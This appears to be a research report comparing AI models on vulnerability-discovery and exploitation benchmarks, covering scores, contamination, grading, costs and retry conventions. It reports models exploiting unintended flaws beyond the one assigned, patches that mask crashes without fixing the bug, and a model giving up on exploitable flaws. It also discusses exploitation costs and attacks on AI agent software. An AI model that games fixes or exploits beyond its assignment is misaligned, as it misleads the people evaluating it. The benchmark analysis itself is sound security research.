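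Contamination is a bigger concern for Cybench now than when it came out. At that time, nearly half of its tasks were too recent to be in the training data of most of the models tested. The tasks all date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers put their code and data online, including a script that solves each task. Claude Opus 4.5's training data runs to May 2025, so it could include every task and solution. Mythos Preview, a newer model, scored 100%, but the score doesn't show how much the model remembered from training.

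Wang, Shi and colleagues checked CyberGym for contamination by comparing each model's success on flaws published before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, which suggests that memorization didn't help it. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws but only 5.6% of the later ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the four models they checked. But GPT-4.1 had only 142 later flaws to attempt, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

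Nobody can repeat this check on the newest models with the same tasks, because CyberGym's most recent flaw dates from April 2025 and these models may be trained on later data. The researchers also argue that a model can't look up the reasoning needed to construct an input. That makes pure memorization less likely, but a model that has seen the patch might still find the flaw more quickly.

### CyberGym-E2E: from discovery to patch

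In June 2026, much of the same team released *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that removes the description. It contains 920 flaws from 139 projects. The model gets only the code and the tools to build the program, and it has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch.

The grader first checks that the input crashes the original program. It then applies the model's patch and checks that the crash is gone and the project's own tests still pass. A model that passes these checks has succeeded, even if it found a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. As an extra check, the grader tests whether the patch stops the crash caused by the known flaw.

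The researchers allowed $10 and 90 minutes per task. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 without the spending limit, because it costs more to run than the other models. For comparison, they ran a patch-only test in which the model received a crashing input and had to repair the flaw.

| Model | Patch-only test | Finds a crash | Also patches it | Patch also stops the known crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
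| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding a crash was the main obstacle. Once GPT-5.4 had found one, it produced a patch that passed the tests 97% of the time (65.9 ÷ 67.9). However, Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of these patches only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the underlying bug in place.

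The last two columns differ so much because most successful runs fixed something other than the known flaw. The 67.9% is the relevant figure for whether a model can find at least one memory error in an old version of a program, while the last column is closer to its chance of catching one particular flaw. That chance matters to defenders because an attacker may find the flaw that they missed.

The benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Every project contains at least one flaw, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model behaves when there is nothing to find. It also doesn't measure how many false alarms a maintainer would receive. According to the paper, successful agents began by reading a description of the vulnerability, although the discovery setting is supposed to withhold it. This may be an error in the write-up, but if some agents did have descriptions, the discovery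 scores are too high.

Contamination is also hard to rule out. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the flaws published before its training data ended and 13.0% of those published later. The difference isn't statistically significant but is large enough to justify testing more cases. Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both groups.

### Is there still an unsaturated test of discovery?

CyberGym-E2E probably now provides an unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Epoch AI had said on 11 June 2026 that none existed. In the best published result, a model found a crash in about two-thirds of the tasks, so better models could still score higher.

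That may change soon, because the paper has no results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or any newer model. Anthropic has a private test that also uses projects from OSS-Fuzz and gives its lowest level of credit for a crash. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.8 found a crash in 61.5% of cases on that test, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. The tasks differ, so these scores don't predict how the models would do on CyberGym-E2E, but they suggest that crash scores there could soon approach the maximum.

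Another candidate is *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the security company Wiz that has a category for vulnerabilities in code. Opus 4.6, the top model overall, scored 49.4% in that category. It is less clear how much of this score reflects unaided discovery.

### What old benchmarks are still good for

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, says his company had concluded by late 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. He wants tests that involve longer attacks in realistic environments and measure how much effort the attacks take.

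Slater's company sells that kind of testing, and he gives no scores to support his claim. But he is right that a buyer or a regulator can no longer use Cybench and CyberGym to tell which of the leading models is more dangerous. Results on small, isolated tasks were never good evidence that a model could attack a defended company.

The same tests are still useful for measuring weaker models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which trained its own hacking models, used CyberGym and capture-the-flag tasks for its main comparisons in September 2026. It reserved ExploitGym and ExploitBench for testing the limits of what the models could do. This makes sense because a hard exploit test can't show which of two models is better if both score close to zero. LLM Stats lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39% on Cybench, so that benchmark could still measure a successor's progress.

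Researchers can also use old benchmarks to track progress over several years. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of its lead came from newer and harder tests, but the older ones add results from earlier models to compare it with.

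Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced a public observatory from the CyberGym team that tracks the benchmark alongside CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym. Scores on the older CyberGym benchmark could be especially useful for models that anyone can download, since a developer can't withdraw such a model after release. If one of them reached 80% on CyberGym, the result would add nothing to what is known about the best AI systems, but anyone with suitable hardware could then reproduce most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark without a developer's permission.

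## Benchmarks that require a working exploit

The best models now produce a crash on most benchmark tasks, but far fewer can turn the crash into an attack. Two preprints from May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, test that harder step. ExploitGym covers many kinds of software, and its main results come from tests with the software's defenses switched off. ExploitBench uses a single well-defended program with its defenses on. Both give the model a known flaw, so their scores are little evidence of how well it can find one.

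### ExploitGym

An ExploitGym task starts where a CyberGym task ends, with an input that triggers the flaw. The model also gets a description of the flaw, the source code and the compiled program, but normally not the patch. In the photo viewer example, the model would get the photo whose caption crashes the program and would have to turn it into a photo that takes control of the viewer.

The target runs in a separate container, which the model can attack and reset any number of times. The container holds a freshly generated flag in a place that only code with forbidden privileges can read, so submitting the correct flag is strong evidence that the model ran such code. The flag doesn't show which flaw the model used, so a second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model used a flaw other than the intended one or copied a published exploit. Wang and colleagues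 count an attempt as a success only if it passes both checks.

The 898 cases consist of 520 flaws in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each case, with the defenses off. The researchers then turned on standard defenses and repeated the tasks a model had solved. The last column below totals their results for the three kinds of software.

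| Model | Flags captured | Successes, defenses off | Successes, defenses on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Defenses stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. The 45 that survived are 5% of all cases. A full rerun would probably have produced a few more, because luck affects every attempt and the researchers didn't retest the cases a model had failed the first time.

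One of GPT-5.4's successes shows how little a crash can reveal about a bug's danger. GPT-5.4 was given a five-line script that crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. It worked out the flaw behind the script and built an exploit that ran its own code. The researchers had switched the defenses off for this test, and GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit the flaw when they switched them back on.

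Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are much closer in flags captured (226 to 210) than in successes (157 to 120). GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags through an unintended flaw, which doesn't count as a success. When a model did this, it had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided the supplied flaw was useless and searched for another, in a few cases by running a fuzzer. The flag count is arguably the better guide to danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the success count is more useful to a maintainer judging how serious a particular flaw is.

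### What could distort the ExploitGym scores

Nobody knows the highest possible score, because many of the benchmark's cases have no known exploit. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws, including some in longer runs, so at least 27% are exploitable. The paper doesn't estimate the true share, but the team privately told Epoch AI that it was probably 60–70%. If so, Mythos Preview exploited 25–30% of the exploitable flaws.

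Some failures had little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. According to Wang and colleagues, its runs often ended early with the conclusion that a flaw couldn't be exploited. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 102 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

The two-hour limit also limited some models' results. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after two hours. They didn't give GPT-5.5 the extra time, so it is unclear whether a longer limit would have widened the gap.

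Mythos Preview had slightly different instructions from the other models, in an additional file called CLAUDE.md, although Cheng and colleagues write that every model had identical prompts. The file may have made no difference, but Wang and colleagues report no run without it.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself, and only a Claude-based judge scored them. For the other models, a GPT-5.5-based judge also scored each attempt, and people settled disagreements. The researchers checked both judges against human experts on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge was right every time, while the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unintended flaw. That is too few mistakes to explain Mythos Preview's lead. Even if the Claude judge had accepted one in four such exploits, only about 23 of the 157 successes would be wrong, leaving 134.

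Seven of the paper's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the two from Anthropic also co-wrote the launch post for Mythos Preview. The paper says that the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments. The researchers needed some cooperation from the companies to get access to a restricted model and permission to test with safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had used any tools. The scores therefore show what the models can do for someone the filters don't stop, not for an ordinary customer.

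### ExploitBench

ExploitBench was a response to the argument over Mythos Preview. David Brumley, one of its two authors, works at the security company Bugcrowd. He writes on the company's website that some articles called the model the end of human application security while others called it over-hyped, and that he wanted data instead.

The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, all reported in 2024 or later. The model gets the patch for each flaw but no input that triggers it. V8 runs with the defenses it has in normal use, including its inner sandbox. Lee and Brumley grade 16 separate abilities in five tiers instead of giving a single pass or fail. For each tier, the table gives the number of flaws on which each model showed at least one ability from that tier. The two abilities in the top tier are listed separately.

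| Tier | What the model has to do | Abilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | Reach the code that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | Build a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | Build a primitive that works outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Choose which instruction runs next | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
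| 1 | Run the attacker's own code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from the main setup, in which every model used the same plain scaffold. Each model had three runs at each flaw and was credited with any ability it showed in at least one of them. A run could last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use.

A program grades every exploit, so there is no judge to mislead. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader places a random number at some address and checks that the exploit returns it. The exploit has to pass three times, with memory rearranged before each repeat. This defeats exploits that rely on a memory address copied from an earlier run or a published exploit. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses like these, and none earned credit.

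The bottom two tiers are easier than they look because the patch shows where the flaw is, and many V8 patches include a test that triggers it. Even the top tier falls well short of a successful attack on a person's computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab, which leaves the attacker inside Chrome's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the exploits work on other versions of V8 or evade security software, and they warn against reading the scores as a rate of real attacks.

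Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic gave them credits to run its models but had no part in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This discrepancy is less serious than it would be in ExploitGym, because automatic grading makes it harder for whoever runs the test to influence the score. But the released transcripts cover only the publicly available models, so outsiders can't check the Mythos Preview runs.

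### Where the models get stuck

Dividing each count in the table by the one above it gives a conditional rate, the share of flaws at one tier that also reached the next.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| From reaching the code to triggering the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |
| From triggering it to a primitive inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| From there to a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
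| From there to running code | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The sandbox is clearly the hardest step for Mythos Preview, which got past it on 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) where it reached tier 3. Lee and Brumley write that the model "exhibits no boundary inside the ladder" and that its chance of moving from tier 3 to tier 2 is essentially 1, but they are describing only the 21 flaws on which it reached tier 2 or higher. Those 21 exclude every case where the model failed at this step, so its success rate on them is necessarily 100%.

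The rate is even lower for individual runs. Mythos Preview reached tier 3 in 99 runs and tier 2 in 41 (41%), so having three tries at each flaw helped a lot. GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 in 31 runs and tier 2 in two (6%).

These rates are rough. They assume that a flaw which reached one tier also passed the tiers below, although the grader awards each ability separately. GPT-5.5's 15% is based on 13 flaws, so its 95% interval is about 4% to 42%, compared with 44% to 74% for Mythos Preview. Those 13 flaws were also probably easier than average, since a weaker model tends to get that far only on easier ones. A comparison on the same flaws might show a larger gap.

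The sandbox is also where a better model would gain the most. If Mythos Preview had got past it on 90% of the 35 flaws, and its success rate at the last step had stayed the same, it would have run code on 27 flaws instead of 18. If it had instead triggered all 41 flaws, and its success rate at every later step had stayed the same, it would have run code on only 20.

### What an exploited flaw costs

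Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $203.93 each. It made three runs at each of 41 flaws, for a total of 123 runs and about $25,100. It exploited 18 of the flaws, at an average cost of about $1,400 per exploited flaw, including failed runs.

Lee and Brumley's leaderboard gives a smaller figure of about $220 for a typical successful run as of 18 May. This figure is correct, but like the $50 cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, it covers only successful runs, and nobody knows beforehand which runs will succeed.

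The $1,400 cost per exploit also depends on how many times the attacker tries each flaw. On the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, it typically succeeded in two of its three runs. One run at each of the 41 flaws would have cost about $8,400 and produced perhaps 12 exploits, at about $700 each. The third try adds a few more exploits at a much higher price per exploit. For comparison, Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of any of these flaws against the version of V8 it currently uses, although those exploits have to work on Google's servers.

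Cost per exploited flaw is a poor way to compare models. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, at an average of $10 per run. It exploited one flaw in 123 runs, or about $1,200 per exploited flaw, slightly less than Mythos Preview. But an attacker with $25,000 could exploit 18 of the flaws with Mythos Preview, whereas with GPT-5.5 they might only exploit the same flaw repeatedly.

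The cost is much lower when the targets are easier. On ExploitGym with the defenses off, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task across all 898 cases, or about $260 per success. Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview.

### Why the gap between the models differs

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 on ExploitGym and by 18 to 0 on ExploitBench. The gap between the models looks much larger on ExploitBench, but splitting ExploitGym's results by software and defenses removes most of the disagreement between the two benchmarks.

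| ExploitGym cases | Mythos Preview, off | GPT-5.5, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 71 | 25 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 27 | 17 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 22 | 3 | 8 |

With V8's defenses on, which is roughly what ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 17 to 3. With the defenses off, it leads by only 38 to 27. So its largest advantage over GPT-5.5 seems to be in defeating V8's defenses, but ExploitGym's headline score comes from tests without them.

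GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, however. It exploited almost twice as many flaws as Mythos Preview with the defenses off, and eight to Mythos Preview's three with them on. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to treat skill at exploiting V8 as skill at exploitation in general.

The tools also differed. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 always ran in Codex. In ExploitBench's main setup it had only the plain scaffold, and with Codex it built a tier 3 primitive on 20 flaws instead of 13. Its only code execution in the paper also came with Codex, though the leaderboard listed a second by 18 May. These results narrow the gap with Mythos Preview slightly.

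Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit penalizes models that respond slowly. Within ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls per task and Mythos Preview averaged 289. The time limit may therefore have favored GPT-5.5, although some of the difference in calls could come from how the two models work.

The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on which ExploitBench score you quote. On Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, Mythos Preview averages about 9.6 of the 16 abilities in the main setup, and GPT-5.5 in Codex averages about 5.5. That average makes Mythos Preview look less than twice as good, because every model earns points for the easy tiers. The number of flaws on which a model ran its own code is closer to what people mean by exploiting software.

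### Anthropic's Firefox test

Anthropic's Firefox test, which produced the 181 exploits, also required the model to run code. Anthropic counted every successful attempt, almost all of which exploited the same two bugs, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench count each flaw once.

The prompt told the model which of the test's 50 groups of crashes to start with, but the model was also supposed to look through the available crashes and choose the most promising. Mythos Preview kept choosing the same ones. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is 4 to 1 when counted by distinct bugs, rather than 181 to 2. The test ran with Firefox's sandbox and other outer defenses off, which makes it closer to ExploitGym's easier setting than to ExploitBench.

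Once a model has exploited a bug, exploiting it again is very weak evidence that the model could exploit a different one. If the 250 attempts had been at 250 different flaws, the 72.4% success rate would have a standard error of less than three percentage points, and we could expect about the same rate on similar new flaws. The drop to 4.4% without the two bugs would be almost impossible if the original attempts had been independent tests of the same skill.

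The repeated attempts do show that Mythos Preview reliably finds and exploits an easy bug when one is available. This matters because an attacker with many crashes to choose from would also pick the easiest to exploit.

Anthropic gave half credit when a model gained some control over a crash but couldn't run code. *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarizes the system card's charts, reports that Mythos Preview earned at least half credit in 84.0% of attempts with the two bugs included and 85.2% with them removed. The model made some progress about as often on the remaining, harder bugs, but it rarely finished the exploit.

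Sonnet 4.6 improved when Anthropic removed the two bugs, earning at least half credit in 12.0% of attempts instead of 4.4%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the model had recognized the two bugs as promising but failed to exploit them, and that without them it spent its effort on bugs it could exploit. Scores on this test therefore depend on which bugs a model chooses as well as its ability to write an exploit.

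### Newer models

Most available exploit scores for models released since June 2026 come from the developers, including Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1. LLM Stats lists a 78.0% ExploitBench score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but marks it as self-reported, and it has no verified score for any model. Epoch AI takes its ExploitBench results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so a score that appears in both places was measured only once.

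It isn't clear what Fable 5's score of 78.0% measures. LLM Stats calls the score "Cap%" and describes it as the share of challenges in which the model captures the target. That would be 32 of the 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. But "Cap" could also stand for capabilities, which would mean Fable 5 showed an average of 12.5 of the 16, compared with about 9.6 for Mythos Preview. The second reading seems more likely because the leaderboard reports the same average. Either result would be a clear improvement over Mythos Preview, but only the first would measure how many flaws the model can fully exploit.

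ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, too few to distinguish models of similar skill. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of them, or 44%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. A newer model that exploited 21 would not clearly be better. Mythos Preview itself reached 21 when Cheng and colleagues combined the main runs with a second set, in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. It exploited 18 flaws in the main runs and 16 in the second set, but only 13 in both.

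### AgentXploit-Bench: finding and exploiting, scored separately

ExploitGym and ExploitBench can't show whether a model would have found the flaws itself. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scored discovery and exploitation separately and together. Its benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, contains 72 publicly known flaws from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents, which are programs that connect a language model to files, websites and other tools.

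The researchers tested their own system, which uses one agent to search the code and another to attack the running program. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex. The rates below are averages over three runs.

| Mode | What the system gets | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Discovery only | The code | Identifying how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation | 71.8% |
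| Exploitation only | A description of the flaw and the running program | A working attack | 88.0% |
| End to end | The code and the running program | Both | 59.3% |

A separate program checks whether the attack worked, for example by testing whether a protected file has changed, so the system can't pass just by producing output that claims success.

If finding and exploiting flaws were independent skills, the end-to-end rate should be about 63% (0.718 × 0.880), close to the actual 59.3%. In one run that the researchers examined in detail, the system found 52 of the 72 flaws and exploited 43 of them (83%), so 20 of its 29 failures occurred during discovery.

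Here, finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, whereas the Firefox results suggest the reverse for browser flaws. Many of the 72 flaws resemble the one in the photo-sharing site that shows visitors other people's albums. They let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder or slip a command into an input, without needing to corrupt memory. A model's weakness at browser exploits would therefore do little to reassure someone running AI agents.

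Flaws were harder to both find and exploit when the attack begins in outside material that the agent reads later, such as a document. The system found 59.0% of these 13 flaws and exploited 71.8% when told about the flaw. With so few cases, one more or one fewer success changes the rate in a single run by almost eight points.

The overall rates also depend heavily on one project, GPT_Academic, which supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. In the first run, the system succeeded on 19 of those (86%) but on only 24 of the other 50 (48%). The flaws date from 2023 to 2025, so some may have been in the model's training data. Liang and colleagues checked for this by renaming functions, deleting comments and moving files in 20 of the cases. The discovery rate fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%, so the model was probably not just recognizing familiar code.

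The discovery score doesn't account for false alarms, and neither do most benchmarks in this area. For one project, OpenHands, the researchers checked all five candidate flaws the system reported. Two were valid flaws of the kind the benchmark covers, one was a real security problem outside its scope, and two were false alarms. Across all the projects, the system also found eight genuine vulnerabilities that earned no credit because they weren't among the benchmark's targets.

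## How attempts, budgets, tools and cheating change a score

A model's benchmark score can change a great deal when somebody else runs the test. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898 flaws, or 13.4%. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI later gave the model's score as 25.95%, which is equivalent to 233 flaws. Counting every captured flag, including those reached through an unintended flaw, would explain only part of the increase, because GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper. More time, more attempts or better tools could explain the rest. Anyone who compared the 233 with Mythos Preview's 157 would conclude that GPT-5.5 was better at exploitation, but the paper found the opposite.

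### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% success rate has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@3 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
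| 1% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 66% | 94% | 99.7% |

Extra attempts can reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally, but they also hide differences between strong models. At pass@16, which counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts scores almost the same as one that always succeeds.

The formula applies to a single task, and it gives the wrong answer if *p* is an average over tasks of different difficulty. ExploitBench's main runs gave Mythos Preview three runs at each of 41 flaws, and it got past V8's sandbox in a third of them (41 of 123 runs). If all the flaws had been equally hard, the model would have succeeded at least once on about 29 of them (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%). The actual number was 21, because it succeeded repeatedly on some flaws and never on others. For the same reason, nobody can calculate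 a benchmark's pass@16 from its average pass@1.

### When an attacker can retry

Best-of-many scores are the right measure for an attacker who can practice in private. Someone who wants to attack the photo viewer can install it at home and let a model try a hundred times. The failures cost money but alert nobody, and the attacker needs only one working exploit.

On a victim's live network, a failed attempt may crash a server or set off an alarm. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to detection with probability *d*, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are detected will succeed with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With a 10% success rate per try, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 18% if the risk of detection after each failure is 50%, and about 53% if that risk is 10%. Both are well below the 81% that pass@16 would give for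 the same success rate per try.

Many real attacks involve both situations, since the attacker develops an exploit in private and then uses it on somebody else's machine. ExploitBench reflects this fairly well, because it gives a model many chances to write an exploit but requires the finished exploit to work three times out of three.

Best-of-many scoring also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. A captured flag shows this immediately. But if a model writes 16 vulnerability reports and only one is right, it gets a perfect pass@16 score even though a maintainer has to read 15 false alarms.

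### The conventions in use

Developers don't always count attempts the same way, even within a single document. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench and a cyber range (a simulated network), and Epoch AI lists a different way of counting attempts for each of the three.

| Test | How the testers count attempts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | pass@12, from 16 runs |
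| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | average success per attempt |
| Anthropic's smart-contract test | pass@8 |
| Anthropic's Firefox test | average success per attempt, five attempts per group of crashes |
| The UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks | average success per attempt |
| Cybench | average success per attempt |
| ExploitGym | one attempt |
| ExploitBench | best of three, with the average also reported |

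OpenAI says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run). If a model solves a task in only one of its 16 runs, a random 12 of those runs would include the success 75% of the time, so the task would normally count as 0.75. But if OpenAI picks the best 12, they will always include the success, and the published pass@12 equals pass@16.

Outsiders sometimes disagree about how many attempts a benchmark score reflects. Epoch AI treats CyberGym scores as single attempts, while Lee and Brumley describe them as the best of 30. If a leaderboard mixes the two kinds of score, its ranking of the models means very little.

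None of these conventions is wrong in itself, but comparing scores from different conventions causes problems. Academic benchmarks tend to use one attempt or a few because researchers have to pay for them, while a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has good reason to look at its best result from 16 attempts.

### Time, tokens, turns and money

Every test also has to stop at some point, and stopping at a spending limit favors models that are cheap to run. In the CyberGym-E2E tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found a crash in 39.7% of tasks with a $10 limit and 66.3% without it. Attackers pay for runs too, so a spending limit is a sensible way to study what attacks cost. But prices can change for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. Lee and Brumley halved the cost of a run by sending requests directly to the models' developers instead of through a reseller, and the models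 did no better or worse.

Time limits favor models that respond quickly. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox in two runs, which averaged 181 turns and 7.7 hours. Mythos Preview needed slightly more turns, 206, but only 2.1 hours. GPT-5.5's average is rough because its two runs differed greatly in length, but it shows how a two-hour limit could penalize a model for its provider's slow servers.

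Lee and Brumley, who limit turns instead of time, point out that the number of turns varied about eightfold between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Most of that variation doesn't come from differences in speed. Each model's average number of calls divided by its average running time ranges from 2.1 to 5.4 calls per minute, a factor of about 2.6. The model with the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to give up early and would probably have done the same under a turn limit.

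A turn limit favors models that do more in each turn. The amount of text per turn varied roughly threefold among the models that Lee and Brumley tested. Lee and Brumley's instructions also encourage models to run several commands at once. If a batch counts as one turn, models that batch their work get more done within the limit. A token limit, which restricts how much text a model can process or write, instead penalizes models that think at length.

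A score is a lower bound when many runs hit the time limit. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%, according to Wang and colleagues. Mythos Preview got a six-hour rerun and GPT-5.5 didn't, but GPT-5.5 might have gained at least as much from the extra time because it had been cut off more often.

Testers can publish results at several limits instead of relying on one arbitrary limit. OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 plots scores at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. If scores are still rising at the highest setting, the model could probably do better with more reasoning.

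### Coaching and scaffolds

ExploitBench directly tests how much the scaffold matters. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley's scaffold sent the model short messages. One, sent after 50 turns without a submission, told the model to test what it had. Another, sent with a quarter of the turns left, told it to focus on the best result it could still achieve. A third, sent if the model tried to stop early, asked it to continue.

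The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to build a primitive inside V8's sandbox. Lee and Brumley call this the engine tier.

| Model | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching, but with coaching GPT-5.5 reaches this tier on almost three times as many flaws. A reader who saw only one set of results would misjudge how much the models' ranking depends on the setup.

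Gemini's drop may be due to interrupted runs rather than the coaching. About three times as many of its runs ended early because connections to Google's service failed. It also reached the faulty code on fewer flaws, 29 instead of 40, even though the patch shows where that code is.

GPT-5.5 also improved only in the middle tiers. It got past the sandbox on one flaw with coaching and two without. Differences of one or two flaws could easily be luck, but there is no sign that coaching helped with the hardest step. Running GPT-5.5 in Codex helped about as much as coaching at the engine tier, and cost $10 per run instead of $67.

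None of these setups is clearly the fair one. The plain scaffold is best for comparing models under equal conditions. But attackers will use whatever works, so the best result from any reasonable scaffold is a better guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Low scores without inability

Exploiting a vulnerability during a fair test proves that a model has the skill to do so, but a model can fail for reasons other than lack of skill, such as refusing, stopping early or misunderstanding the task.

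Refusals explain little of the ExploitGym ranking. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.4 succeeded on about 6% of the tasks it accepted, and at that rate it would have solved two or three of those it refused. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have risen from 54 to 90, still well behind GPT-5.5.

Refusals matter far more when the developer's safety filters are on. OpenAI's filters reduced GPT-5.5's score to zero. Positive Technologies' *OpenAI released a comparison of GPT‑5.5 model versions for cybersecurity tasks* (2026) describes three versions of the model with different levels of access, whose responses to identical requests ranged from complete refusal to a proof-of-concept exploit. A low score from the default version shows that the restrictions worked on those requests, but not what the model could do for a user who got around them or had special access.

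Giving up early is harder to separate from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues used the highest effort setting for every model except Opus 4.7, which they ran at a lower one because it often stopped early. Models on ExploitBench are instructed not to give up, and coaching prompts them to continue when they stop, but Opus 4.7 still reached the engine tier on only 12 flaws. So persistence alone doesn't seem enough for it to exploit V8, though persistence might have helped it on ExploitGym's easier programs.

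Instructions can also suit one model better than another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same instructions for every model may have favored some, and that tailored instructions might raise scores. Before treating a low score as evidence that a model is safe, testers should at least read some of the failed runs and try a few other prompts.

### Cheating and faulty graders

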